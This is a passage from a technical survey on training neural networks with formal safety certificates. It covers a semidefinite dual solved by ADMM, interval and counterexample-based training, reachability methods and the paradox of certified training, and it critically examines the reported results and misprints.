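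For the largest network, P has 281 rows before these extra entries: one for the constant 1, 40 for the inputs and 240 for the hidden neurons. There are 722 conditions, three for each neuron, one for the length of the input and one that sets the top-left entry to 1. (Soletskyi and Dalrymple's paper gives the list a as many entries as P has rows. This is a misprint, since a has one entry per condition.)

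Now choose any coefficient qᵢ for each condition and define

S = q₁A₁ + … + q_m A_m − C

For every P that meets the conditions, ⟨C, P⟩ = a·q − ⟨S, P⟩. If S is positive semidefinite, the last term cannot raise the score. This is because P is a sum of matrices of the form uuᵀ, and ⟨S, uuᵀ⟩ = uᵀSu is never negative. No matrix that the relaxation allows can therefore score higher than

U = a·q + b₃

Coefficients q are admissible if they make S positive semidefinite. The dual problem is to find the admissible q with the lowest U.

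The two-neuron network g from earlier shows what such coefficients look like. For any positive number t,

t + 1/t − z₁ − z₂ = (t/2)[(z₁ − 1/t)² + (z₂ − 1/t)² + (z₁ − y₁)² + (z₂ − y₂)²] + t(1 − x₁² − x₂²) − t[z₁(z₁ − y₁) + z₂(z₂ − y₂)]

The earlier proof is the case t = 1. By the same reasoning, the right-hand side is never negative, so every t gives a proof that g is at most t + 1/t. Setting t = 2 gives a valid but loose bound of 2.5, and t = 1 gives 2, the true maximum. In the notation above, q is 1/t for the top-left entry, t for the length limit and for each neuron's equation, and 0 for the inequalities. S is the matrix that produces the squares.

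Suppose a training step multiplies the input weights of both neurons by 1.1, which raises the true maximum to 2.2. The old coefficients for t = 1 still add up to 2, but S is no longer positive semidefinite, so their sum is no longer guaranteed to be a bound, and it is in fact too low. Raising the first coefficient from 1 to 1.27 makes S positive semidefinite again and gives a valid bound of 2.27. Adjusting the other coefficients too lowers the bound to 2.2. Because a small change to the weights needs only a small change to the proof, training can update the proof at each step instead of starting it again.

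### Soundness and tightness

The proof that U is an upper bound is called weak duality. It holds for any network and any admissible q, and soundness requires only this proof.

The bound is tight only if the lowest U that any admissible q achieves equals the relaxation's maximum. The difference between the two is called the duality gap, and Soletskyi and Dalrymple assume it is zero. If it weren't, the networks they certify would still be safe, but the constraint would exclude more safe networks than it needs to.

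The assumption can be proved for their problem. Josz and Henrion (2014), in *Strong duality in Lasserre's hierarchy for polynomial optimization*, use the standard result that there is no duality gap if the original problem's set of optimal solutions is non-empty and bounded. Running the network on any input in the region gives a matrix that meets every condition of the relaxation. In the proof of their scaling theorem, Soletskyi and Dalrymple show that the diagonal entries of P cannot exceed a limit set by the weights. Because P is positive semidefinite, this limits all its other entries. The relaxation therefore maximises a linear function over a closed, bounded, non-empty set, so the result applies to both the ball and the box.

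Even without a gap, the best coefficients may be enormous or may not exist, with U only approaching its lowest value as q grows without limit. The relaxation needs a strictly feasible matrix to rule this out, meaning one that meets every condition and has only positive eigenvalues. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, found that such matrices disappear as networks get deeper. They tested networks with 20 neurons per layer that classified tiny images of digits. The largest value that a feasible matrix's smallest eigenvalue could take averaged about 0.00002 with two layers and a few billionths with eight, and was indistinguishable from zero with ten. Their solver finished 98 per cent of the problems at eight layers, 18 per cent at ten and none at sixteen, even though it used far more digits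 of precision than ordinary software.

Ueda and colleagues describe this as a threat to strong duality. Because the allowed matrices are bounded, the practical danger is numerical instability rather than a duality gap. Soletskyi and Dalrymple's networks have only two hidden layers, and at that depth nearly all of Ueda's small problems were solvable. But on wider benchmark networks, with 100 neurons per layer and two to nine layers, Ueda and colleagues found that the smallest eigenvalues were always at or near zero. They also found that the extra conditions on each neuron's range make strict feasibility harder to achieve, so adding them to Soletskyi and Dalrymple's relaxation might make training less stable.

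The relaxation can be loose even when there is no duality gap. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) studied a least-squares version of the attack problem. With one hidden layer, the semidefinite relaxation is exact under mild assumptions, but with several it is usually loose. The bound for a network with two hidden layers will therefore usually be above the true maximum.

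### Joint training in 2018

The idea of training weights and dual coefficients together comes from Raghunathan and colleagues, who used it in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*. Their digit classifier had one hidden layer of 500 neurons. For each pair of classes, they built a matrix M from the weights and needed the maximum of ⟨M, P⟩ over positive semidefinite matrices whose diagonal entries are at most 1. The dual of that problem is to choose a list of numbers k that minimises

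D · e(M − diag(k)) + Σ max(kᵢ, 0)

where D is the number of rows, diag(k) has k on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and e is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if all the eigenvalues are negative.

This dual gives a valid bound for every list k, because when k is too small to give a proof, the eigenvalue term adds enough to the bound to cover the shortfall. Ordinary gradient training can therefore adjust k along with the weights. The correction can be large. D is 1,285 for this network, so an eigenvalue of only 0.01 adds almost 13 before the conversion to a score.

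Raghunathan and colleagues added these bounds to the loss as penalties. They first gave every pair of classes the same penalty weight, but got a better network when each pair had its own. After every 20 passes through the training data, they reset the weights to give more to the pairs that most often produced the worst case. A standard solver took about 10 minutes for each pair, or about 8 hours for all 45. Each training step avoided the solver by computing only the leading eigenvectors of nine matrices, one for each pair that included a randomly chosen class. At the end of training, the bounds from k were very close to those from an exact solution.

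They also compared their network with one of the same design that Kolter and Wong had trained with a linear bound. The table shows the share of test images that an attack could make each network misclassify by changing each pixel by up to 0.1, and the upper limit each method could prove on that share.

| Bound used in training | Error under attack | Semidefinite limit | Linear limit |
|---|---|---|---|
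| Semidefinite | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear | 22% | 93% | 26% |

The bound used to train each network gives a useful guarantee for that network, while the other bound gives almost none. Joint training evidently works largely by finding networks that suit one particular bound.

Soletskyi and Dalrymple use the later multi-layer relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues, with a single region for the whole class and a fixed limit on the bound instead of a penalty. The multi-layer relaxation does not limit the diagonal of P directly, so they keep the condition on S and enforce it with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) had already used ADMM to train networks with a semidefinite bound on the Lipschitz constant, the most the output can change per unit of distance the input moves. *Neural network training under semidefinite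 constraints* (2022) later replaced ADMM with logarithmic barriers for the same kind of constraint.

### The augmented Lagrangian

With the dual in place of the bound, the training problem becomes

minimise L(θ), subject to a·q + b₃ ≤ 0 and S = q₁A₁ + … + q_m A_m − C, with S positive semidefinite

The unknowns are now the weights θ, the coefficients q and the matrix S. Soletskyi and Dalrymple turn the first constraint into an equation, U + s = 0, by adding a slack variable s ≥ 0. They treat S as a separate unknown and measure how far it is from the matrix that q defines:

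R = q₁A₁ + … + q_m A_m − C − S

The proof is complete when R = 0 and U ≤ 0. Until then, the algorithm reduces the augmented Lagrangian, which combines the loss with a multiplier and a squared penalty for each constraint:

L(θ) + λ(U + s) − ⟨P, R⟩ + (U + s)²/(2ρ) + ‖R‖²/(2μ)

Here λ is the multiplier on the bound, as in the previous section, and P is a matrix with one multiplier for each entry of R. ‖R‖² is the sum of the squares of R's entries. Because ρ and μ appear in the denominators, larger values mean weaker penalties. (Soletskyi and Dalrymple write y for q, X for P and −x for λ. The letters here avoid clashes with the inputs and the region.)

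The multiplier matrix is called P, like the matrix in the relaxation, because at a solution where the constraint is active it equals λ times the relaxation's best matrix, so the algorithm also solves the original maximisation.

### The seven steps

Minimising the augmented Lagrangian over all the unknowns at once would be hard, but q, S and s each have an exact formula when the other unknowns are fixed. ADMM uses these formulas in turn and adjusts the multipliers in between.

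1. **Solve for q.** The Lagrangian is quadratic in q, so setting its derivative to zero gives a system of linear equations:

   (AAᵀ/μ + aaᵀ/ρ) q = A(S + C)/μ + A(P) − a(b₃ + s)/ρ − λa

For any matrix M, A(M) is the list ⟨A₁, M⟩, …, ⟨A_m, M⟩, and AAᵀ is the m × m matrix with entries ⟨Aᵢ, Aⱼ⟩.

2. **Update S.** Compute V = q₁A₁ + … + q_m A_m − C − μP, find its eigenvalues and eigenvectors, and rebuild it with every negative eigenvalue replaced by zero. The result is the closest positive semidefinite matrix to V. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) has eigenvalues 3 and −1. Removing the −1 leaves a matrix in which all four entries are 1.5.

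3. **Update the matrix multiplier.** Replace P with P − 1.6·R/μ. The factor of 1.6 comes from earlier work on ADMM for fixed semidefinite problems, where the theory allows factors up to about 1.618.

4. **Check the tolerance.** If ‖R‖ is greater than a chosen tolerance δ, go back to step 1 and leave s, λ and the weights unchanged.

5. **Update the slack.** Set s = max(0, −ρλ − U). (The paper describes the Lagrangian here as quadratic in S, but it means the slack s.)

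6. **Update the multiplier on the bound.** Replace λ with λ + α(U + s)/ρ, where α is a step size.

7. **Update the weights.** Take one gradient step on θ with learning rate η, recompute the matrices Aᵢ and C, the list a and the bias b₃ from the new weights, and go back to step 1.

Steps 1 to 4 form an inner loop that repairs the proof for the current weights. Steps 5 to 7 then change the weights once.

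Step 6 works like the multiplier update in the previous section. With the settings used at d = 40, a bound of 0.3 raises λ by only 0.0025 each time, so λ adjusts over hundreds of weight updates. When the bound is well below 0, λ shrinks by the fraction α. Since α is at most 1, λ cannot become negative.

In step 7, the stored matrix P provides the gradient of the bound. If the inner loop has fully converged, the gradient step is the same as a step on

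L(θ) + (λ + (U + s)/ρ)·U(θ)

with the number in front of U(θ) held fixed. Without P, the algorithm would have to solve the whole semidefinite problem to find out how each weight affects the bound. The last bias shows the balance most simply. Raising it by a small amount raises U by the same amount, so the constraint pushes it down with a force of λ + (U + s)/ρ. The loss pushes it up when outer points score too low. At a solution the two forces cancel.

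### Cost and convergence

One pass through the steps takes O(n³) operations, where n is the number of rows of P. Finding the eigenvalues in step 2 takes O(n³), and so does solving the linear equations in step 1, because the number of conditions grows only in proportion to n. Building the table AAᵀ entry by entry would take O(n⁴). Soletskyi and Dalrymple avoid this by writing each Aᵢ as a diagonal matrix plus a low-rank matrix, which makes the products faster to compute. The table depends only on the weights, so the inner loop can reuse it.

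In the experiments, an iteration took about 10 milliseconds at d = 20 and 40 milliseconds at d = 40. Doubling the size of the problem should multiply the time by eight once the cubic term dominates, so the fourfold increase suggests that these networks are too small for that. If the time grew cubically from d = 40 onwards, a network of the same proportions for 784-pixel digit images would need about five minutes per iteration. The 30,000 iterations used at d = 40 would then take more than three months on the same computer.

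Soletskyi and Dalrymple describe their training as taking polynomial time, which is true of each iteration. However, no theorem limits the number of iterations, and they set the maximum for each network size themselves. The weights make the problem non-convex, so the algorithm might not converge to the best network, or at all. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses a similar ADMM scheme and states the same limitation.

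More is known about the inner loop, where the weights are fixed and the problem is convex. Kang, Jiang and Yang (2025) showed in *Local Linear Convergence of the Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers* that, after a slow initial phase, ADMM's error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per iteration, provided that the ranks of P and S at the solution add up to n. ADMM's reputation for finding rough solutions quickly and accurate ones slowly is therefore only partly deserved. In their difficult cases, where one of the positive eigenvalues was close to zero, ADMM failed to reach high accuracy within a million iterations or 100 hours.

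Step 7 changes the problem as soon as the inner loop meets its tolerance, so the fast phase may never begin. U is therefore only approximate during training, and Soletskyi and Dalrymple recompute the bound with a standard solver when training ends.

### Results

Each network has two hidden layers of width h = 3d, where d is the input dimension. Soletskyi and Dalrymple trained and tested them on a single Apple M2 Pro chip. The table gives the most accurate certified network for each size. "Verification" is the time to recompute the semidefinite bound for the finished network, and the last column is the time α,β-CROWN took to verify the same network.

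| d | h | Accuracy | Iterations | Training | Verification | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 0.918 | 5,000 | 35 s | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| 7 | 21 | 0.953 | 10,000 | 19 s | 0.6 s | 14.3 s |
| 8 | 24 | 0.934 | 10,000 | 22 s | 3 s | 106 s |
| 9 | 27 | 0.930 | 10,000 | 22 s | 2.4 s | 508 s |
| 10 | 30 | 0.969 | 10,000 | 48 s | 2.4 s | 7,484 s |
| 15 | 45 | 0.914 | 10,000 | 64 s | 13 s | timed out |
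| 20 | 60 | 0.930 | 20,000 | 206 s | 10.4 s | timed out |
| 40 | 120 | 0.918 | 30,000 | 1,209 s | 163 s | timed out |

The certificate gives every network a recall of 1.0, so all the mistakes behind the accuracy figures are on outer points.

The method works at sizes where splitting does not. Going from 9 to 10 inputs made α,β-CROWN take almost 15 times as long, while the semidefinite bound took 2.4 seconds in both cases. Soletskyi and Dalrymple compare their 40 dimensions with the six of a quadrotor drone model, the largest system in an earlier paper on verifying neural controllers, but they leave the extension to controllers for later work. The comparison favours their method because a controller acts repeatedly on a moving system and a proof has to cover the combined behaviour of the two, whereas the sphere classifier gives a single answer.

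When the classes were the surfaces of two boxes instead of two spheres, the same training became much less accurate as the number of inputs grew. After 20,000 iterations in each case, accuracy was 0.986 with two inputs, 0.881 with three, 0.825 with four and 0.617 with five. A constant score would get 0.5, so the five-input network learned little about the outer class. On the spheres, a five-input network reached 0.918 after 5,000 iterations. Soletskyi and Dalrymple suspect that the looser bound on boxes is the cause, but they did not test this separately.

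### How reliable the figures are

A network with a valid proof is safe no matter how many earlier training runs failed. The accuracy figures are less reliable, because each comes from the best run of an automated search over five settings. Soletskyi and Dalrymple do not report how much accuracy varies between runs with different random starting weights, or how many runs ended without a certificate. The training times appear to cover only the final run, not the search.

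Soletskyi and Dalrymple probably measured accuracy on a batch of only 256 points, the same batch size they used for their projected gradient attack. All eight accuracies in the table are multiples of 1/256, rounded to three decimals. For example, 0.918 is 235/256 and 0.969 is 248/256. Only about a quarter of three-decimal numbers have this form, so the chance of eight matches by coincidence is about 1 in 50,000. Three of the four accuracies for the boxes do not fit this pattern, so the researchers probably measured those differently.

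With 256 test points, an accuracy of 0.918 has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. Soletskyi and Dalrymple see no sign that accuracy falls as the dimension rises to 40, but the data are also consistent with a fall of a few points. If the search chose the best run by its score on such a small sample, the reported figures are probably a little too high. A much larger test would have been easy, since the sphere problem has unlimited data.

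The paper also gives the best settings for four of the network sizes.

| Setting | Range searched | d = 5 | d = 10 | d = 20 | d = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix penalty μ | 0.1 to 10 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| Bound penalty ρ | 0.1 to 10 | 1.21 | 9.9 | 0.90 | 7.9 |
| Tolerance δ | 0.0001 to 0.01 | 0.0024 | 0.0081 | 0.0037 | 0.0033 |
| Multiplier step α | 0.01 to 1 | 0.046 | 0.28 | 0.020 | 0.066 |
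| Learning rate η | 0.0001 to 0.01 | 0.00265 | 0.0043 | 0.00047 | 0.00021 |

Some details in this list disagree with the results. The list gives 2,000 iterations at d = 5 and 10,000 at d = 20, but the results give 5,000 and 20,000. At d = 40, the list gives a hidden width of 60 instead of 120. The width of 120 must be right, because Soletskyi and Dalrymple describe their largest network as having 240 hidden neurons and about 20,000 parameters. A width of 120 gives 19,561 parameters, and a width of 60 gives only 6,181. The paper does not show which iteration counts are correct. These discrepancies do not affect the safety proofs, but they would make the runs harder to reproduce.

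### How training goes wrong

Soletskyi and Dalrymple found that the tolerance δ was the only critically important setting. If δ is too large, the inner loop stops while R is still far from zero. The coefficients q are then not quite admissible, and U can be lower than the true semidefinite bound, as in the two-neuron example, where the old coefficients gave 2 after the maximum had risen to 2.2. The error can be as large as ‖R‖ times the size of the relaxation's matrix. If that size is 100, a tolerance of 0.0033 allows an error of 0.33. The sign of this failure is that U looks safely negative during training but the recomputed bound is above 0. Soletskyi and Dalrymple call such a network unsafe, but strictly it is only unproven, since its true maximum may still be below 0.

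If δ is too small, the inner loop uses up most of the fixed total of iterations. For example, if each repair of the proof took 100 iterations, a run of 30,000 would update the weights only 300 times. The bound is then accurate, but the classifier has hardly been trained. The signs of this are many inner iterations per weight update and an accuracy that barely rises.

The penalty ρ causes a different problem when it is too small. The constraint pushes the bound down with a force of λ + (U + s)/ρ. At the start of training, with λ and s at zero and a bound of 1, this force is 10 if ρ is 0.1 and about 0.13 if ρ is 7.9. The correct multiplier is never more than ½, so with ρ = 0.1 the constraint is at least 20 times too strong. Training can lower the bound quickly by shrinking the weights, but this pulls every score towards 0 before the network has learned to tell the spheres apart. In such a run,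 the bound stays close to 0 from the first updates while accuracy remains low.

Soletskyi and Dalrymple conclude that a large ρ seems preferable, especially for larger networks. Their best settings support this only weakly, because the best ρ at d = 20, the second-largest size listed, was 0.90. At d = 10 the best value was 9.9, at the edge of the range they searched, so a larger value might have worked better.

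## Training with cheaper bounds or with counterexamples

Semidefinite training computes a tight bound at every step, which takes a lot of computation. Engineers can also train an ordinary network with a looser bound that takes much less computation, or with no bound until a verifier checks the result. Each weight update is then fast, but to make up for the loose or missing bound, engineers usually cut the region into small pieces, retrain after every failed check, or work only with small regions or small networks.

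### A cheap bound in the loss

An upper bound U from interval arithmetic is a simple function of the weights, so ordinary gradient training can reduce it. Adding max(0, U) to the loss penalises the network whenever the bound is above the threshold. If the bound is too loose on the whole region X, the training program can cut X into cells, bound the score on each cell separately and add up the violations:

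Σ max(0, U(q)), taken over all cells q

A network can compute the one-dimensional score |x| − 1.15 as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1.15. For x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic allows both ReLUs to equal 1 at once, which gives an upper bound of 0.85. Splitting the interval at 0 leaves one ReLU off in each half, so both upper bounds are −0.15. The sum of violations falls from 0.85 to 0 without any change to the weights.

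*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) proves two theorems about losses of this kind. If the sum is zero, the property holds on the whole region, because no cell's bound is above the threshold. Conversely, if a network satisfies the property with some margin, and the bounds become exact as cells shrink, then a fine enough set of cells brings the sum to zero. The second theorem applies to a network that is already safe and does not guarantee that training will find one. In classification, the total loss also includes cross-entropy, which never reaches zero, so the stopping rule has to depend only on the violations.

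### Threshold conditions for controllers

Kong and colleagues used this loss to certify controllers for systems whose motion is partly random. The aim is to prove that a system reaches a goal before it enters an unsafe state, with at least a chosen probability. They train a second network V, called a certificate, which assigns a number to every state and must meet four conditions:

- V is at least 0 everywhere.
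- V is at most 1 wherever the system may start.
- V is at least β at every unsafe state.
- At every state outside the goal and the unsafe set, the expected rate of change of V is negative.

Since V falls on average as the system moves, its average value never exceeds the starting limit of 1. If the system enters the unsafe set with probability p, that average is at least βp, so p is at most 1/β. The steady fall also prevents the system from moving forever without reaching either the goal or the unsafe set, so with β = 20 it reaches the goal safely at least 95 per cent of the time.

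Each condition compares the largest or smallest value of some function over a region with a threshold, as the safety property does for the spheres. The fourth condition involves derivatives of V. Kong and colleagues write these derivatives as another network with the same weights, which standard interval arithmetic can bound. They use smooth sigmoid neurons because a ReLU network has no second derivative where its slope changes abruptly.

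Training proceeds as follows:

1. Train V on sampled states to get a reasonable start.
2. Bound every condition on every cell, and take gradient steps that reduce the total violation.
3. From time to time, split the cells with the worst violations and merge neighbouring cells that meet the conditions with room to spare.
4. Stop when the total violation is zero or the computing budget runs out.

If the budget runs out, the algorithm returns "UNSAT", but that only means it found no certificate. One may still exist.

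The table shows how the computation required grew on a standard noisy system that can be defined in any number of dimensions. The figures are averages over five runs.

| State dimension | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

An earlier method, which trains on samples and splits the region only during verification, needed 92,911 cells in two dimensions and ran out of memory in three. Including the bound in the loss evidently makes networks easier to bound, but it is not always faster. The earlier method was about three times as fast on a two-dimensional pendulum.

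The five-dimensional run used the equivalent of 13 cells along each dimension. At that resolution, ten dimensions would need about 117 billion cells. Kong and colleagues therefore gave up splitting in ten dimensions and fitted the last layer of V to a million sampled states. This took 94 seconds, but it guarantees the conditions only outside a set with a probability of up to 0.00013, and there is a very small chance that even this guarantee is wrong. Such a guarantee would be of little use for the sphere problem, because errors that rare can still lie close to typical points.

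The same loss can also train the controller, because the fourth condition depends on what the controller does. Kong and colleagues trained a controller and certificate together for a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, which has to move safely from near-hover to forward flight. The model has only three state variables, but the run took 23 hours and used 167,411 cells.

### Adding counterexamples to the data

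A counterexample loop needs no bound during training. Wei, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros*, built a system that trains small networks for databases and operating systems this way. Ouroboros repeats four steps:

1. Train the network on the data.
2. Test it on counterexamples from earlier rounds, and go back to step 1 if it fails. This avoids running the verifier on a network with obvious faults.
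3. Run a verifier, which either proves the property or finds inputs that violate it.
4. Collect violations from several parts of the region, sample more points around them, label these points as the property requires and add them to the data.

The loop stops when the verifier proves the property. Some properties rule out an answer without specifying the correct one. For example, if a score must stay below 10 and the network gives 20 at a point x, the correct score is unknown. Ouroboros then adds a penalty of max(f(x) − 10, 0) at that point. For the spheres, the equivalent would be max(f(x), 0) at each point of the ball that scores above the threshold.

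One of the networks predicts how long a program will keep a block of memory, and the property forbids predictions more than one category away from the expected lifetime. The network has 13 inputs and 600 hidden neurons. Ordinary training took 5 seconds, a basic loop took 175 seconds and Ouroboros took 25 seconds. The verified network correctly classified 87.6 per cent of ordinary test data, compared with 86.0 per cent for the unverified one. In the three other applications where Wei and colleagues made this comparison, accuracy also changed by less than two percentage points.

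They also compared training with counterexamples to training with a bound in the loss. The task was to predict where a key sits in a sorted database, with a limit on the error for every possible key, including keys not in the database. Adding counterexamples produced a verified network in 4 hours, while training with a bound had not produced one after 24. This is weak evidence against bounds in general, because the penalty that Wei and colleagues describe is the squared difference between the bound and its limit, which is positive even when the bound is safely inside the limit. The one-sided penalty of Kong and colleagues would be zero in that case.

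There is no proof that a counterexample loop ends, since each round of retraining can move the violations somewhere else. The loop also needs the verifier to finish, but it doesn't keep the weights small enough to make verification easy. α,β-CROWN could not finish a single check on the sphere networks above 10 inputs, even though semidefinite training had kept those networks easy to bound, and a loop might need many such checks.

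### Pushing the output set away from a forbidden set

A verifier can also compute the set of all outputs the network produces on the region, and training can move this set away from the forbidden outputs. For a classifier with one score, the output set is the interval from the lowest score to the highest, and the forbidden set is everything above the threshold. In this case, the method enforces the original constraint using the exact maximum score instead of an upper bound.

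In *Constrained Feedforward Neural Network Training via Reachability Analysis*, Chung, Dai and colleagues (2021) trained a network with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and two outputs to keep its outputs out of a forbidden set. A layer of n ReLUs turns a convex shape into as many as 2ⁿ convex pieces, one for each on/off pattern. For each piece, a linear programme gives a number v that is greater than 1 exactly when the piece misses the forbidden set. Training raises v for the pieces that still touch the forbidden set, and the network is safe once no pieces touch it.

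With the constraint, a thousand training steps took about 5 hours instead of half a second. The network's mean squared error rose from 0.0039 to 0.0127 because the function it was trained to match entered the forbidden set.

Chung and Kousik (2025), in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, replaced the list of pieces with a hybrid zonotope, a single description of the whole output set. It has one on/off variable per neuron, so its size grows only linearly with the number of neurons. Checking exactly whether this set overlaps the forbidden one is still a mixed-integer problem, whose solving time can grow exponentially, and its solution gives no useful gradient. They therefore train on a relaxed version, in which each variable can take any value between off and on, and run the exact check every ten steps until it finds no overlap.

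With 20 hidden neurons, this took 13 seconds, while the older method took 947. With 30, it took 18 seconds and the older method failed. The largest network had three layers of 30 neurons and took 490 seconds in total. About half of that was spent on two exact checks, which took 55 and 195 seconds. Each relaxed problem took less than a tenth of a second.

These runs started with networks that already fitted a target function and trained them on the safety loss alone. Chung and Kousik report how long the networks took to become safe, but not how well they still fitted the function afterwards. The times therefore do not measure how long it takes to get a network that is both safe and accurate.

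### Training on a logical property

Adversarial training can encourage a property with less computation. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) start from a logical statement, such as "for every input in this box, the output is at most 0". They translate the condition on the output into a penalty, which for this example is max(0, f(x)). A projected gradient attack searches the box for the input with the highest penalty, and training reduces the penalty there together with the ordinary loss. The translation also handles conditions joined by "and" or "or". Training runs for a fixed number of passes through the data, rather than until the property is proved.

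Their main test used a controller for a gliding drone. The controller has six inputs and hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and it outputs the position of the drone's centre of mass, between 0.181 and 0.193. The table gives the share of attacked inputs on which the network still met each requirement, with the penalty that worked best or tied for best.

| Requirement | Ordinary training | Property in the loss |
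|---|---|---|
| Output at least 0.187 when far above the path | 34% | 98% |
| Output between 0.184 and 0.19 when close to the path at a suitable angle | 0% | 95% |
| Output at most 0.187 when just above the path and diving fast | 0% | 95% |

After this training, compliance on random inputs was 100 per cent for all three requirements, but the attack still found violations in every case, so none of these networks satisfies its property. The percentages are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that each test attacked 64 inputs and that 98 per cent would mean a single failure. The controllers also became less accurate, with the typical error rising from 3 per cent of the output range to between 6 and 10 per cent.

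Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind give almost no formal guarantees. Even when the attack finds no counterexample, a separate verifier must still check the network, and it may not be able to.

This happened in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues, 2024). The network finds the centre of a toy road in a 112 × 112 pixel image and has about 234,000 parameters. Its property was that small changes to the image should barely move the answer. Training with the property greatly improved compliance, but no verifier could prove anything:

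- α,β-CROWN did not support this kind of task without modification.
- Two other verifiers rejected the network's operations, and a third stopped with an error.
- A fourth ran and returned "unknown".
- A fifth gave bounds, but they were nearly useless. After changes of only 0.001 to the normalised image, the horizontal position could be anywhere from 8 to 107 on a scale of 1 to 112.

The bounds for the ordinarily trained network were about the same or slightly tighter, so training against attacks had improved the network's behaviour without making it easier to verify. Bukhari and colleagues partly blame the network's design, since many verifiers do not support its max-pooling and tanh layers. Anyone who wants a proof needs to pick the verifier first and then build a network it supports.

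### The paradox of certified training

Using a tighter bound in the loss has often made results worse in experiments, although one would expect it to help. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same network to classify handwritten digits with five bounds. For each, they measured the share of test images for which the bound used in training could prove that changing each pixel by up to 0.3 would not alter the label.

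| Bound used in training | Certified images |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 86.8% |
| hBox: intervals for unstable neurons, exact formulas for the rest | 83.7% |
| CROWN for the output, intervals for the hidden layers | 75.4% |
| CROWN | 70.2% |
| DeepZ: linear bounds with parallel upper and lower lines | 69.8% |

On an ordinarily trained network, the order was almost reversed, with CROWN certifying the most and intervals the least. Jovanović and colleagues proved that if training always found the best weights, a bound that is never looser than another could not do worse. hBox is always at least as tight as interval arithmetic, but training with it still produced a worse network, so training did not find the best weights.

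They attribute this to two properties of the loss. One is discontinuity. For an unstable neuron, CROWN uses a flat lower line if the neuron's range extends at least as far below zero as above it, and a line of slope 1 otherwise. Suppose the score is −ReLU(y), with y between −1 and u, so the true maximum is 0. When u is 0.99, CROWN uses the flat line and gives a bound of 0. When u is 1.01, it uses the sloping line, and the bound becomes the maximum of −y, which is 1. A tiny change in the weights can therefore turn an exact bound into a useless one, and the gradient just before the jump does not reflect it. hBox is also discontinuous, at the point where a neuron becomes unstable.

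DeepZ has no jumps, but it gives a poor result because its loss is sensitive, meaning that it responds to small weight changes in a strongly non-linear way. DeepZ's lines have slope u/(u − l), where u and l depend on all the earlier weights, and each layer multiplies more of these ratios together. A gradient step that looks good at the current weights can therefore be a bad one. Interval arithmetic has neither the jumps nor the sensitivity. When Jovanović and colleagues altered the tighter bounds to repair one of these faults, they often made another property worse.

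### Interval training in 2026

Much of the later research kept intervals and changed what they are applied to. SABR computes intervals on a smaller box around a point found by an attack. MTL-IBP takes a weighted sum of the interval loss and the loss at an attacked point. Neither loss is a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a stronger verifier has to prove the property after training.

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) compared these methods with older ones after tuning each method with the same 300 training runs per benchmark. Their results for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, depend heavily on the size of the region around each image. The table shows results from their tuned runs, chosen for high certified accuracy.

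| Method | Changes up to 2/255: certified | Changes up to 8/255: certified |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 56.0% | 35.4% |
| CROWN-IBP | 60.9% | 34.4% |
| SABR | 64.4% | 35.0% |
| MTL-IBP | 64.5% | 35.3% |

At the larger radius, plain interval training, a method from 2018, matches its successors on certified accuracy, though they label somewhat more unaltered images correctly. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. At the smaller radius, the newer methods and CROWN-IBP have an advantage over plain interval training. CROWN-IBP starts training with CROWN bounds on the output and moves towards intervals. Training can therefore benefit somewhat from a tighter relaxation, with careful tuning and a gradual change of bound.

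All these figures are probably too high. Kaulen and colleagues followed the common practice in the field of tuning on the test images. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with separate images for tuning, the results were almost always worse.

### Whether this conflicts with the semidefinite results

Although a semidefinite bound is far tighter than intervals on a ball, the paradox may not count against training with it. Jovanović and colleagues studied linear relaxations on small boxes around single images, while Soletskyi and Dalrymple used one ball that holds an entire class. On that ball, bounds that are quick to compute fail for a reason unrelated to how well training goes.

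Interval arithmetic starts from the range of each coordinate, so a certificate for the ball of radius 1 also covers the surrounding cube, where every coordinate lies between −1 and 1. In 40 dimensions, this cube contains almost the entire outer sphere. The coordinates of an outer point are typically about 0.2 in size, and fewer than 3 outer points in a million have a coordinate outside that range of −1 to 1. A network with an interval certificate would therefore have to give nearly every outer point the inner label.

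Linear bounds with exact ranges have the same problem without splitting the ball. Each bound on a neuron is the maximum of a linear formula over the ball. Among outer points, the formula can exceed that maximum only in a single cap, which begins at height 1 on the outer sphere. An outer point in none of these caps satisfies every bound in the proof, layer by layer, including the final bound on its score. Soletskyi and Dalrymple's largest network has 240 hidden neurons, so it needs 481 bounds, two for each neuron and one for the score. In 40 dimensions, 481 caps cover at most 2 in 100,000 outer points, and a network with this certificate must put all the others in the inner class.

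The same count for their 20-dimensional network limits accuracy on the outer class to about 4 per cent, while in 10 dimensions it sets no limit. So with about 20 or more inputs, no choice of weights for a network of this size could be both accurate and certifiable with an unsplit linear bound. The semidefinite bound avoids this restriction because it uses the constraint on the input's total length, which the cube and the caps leave out.

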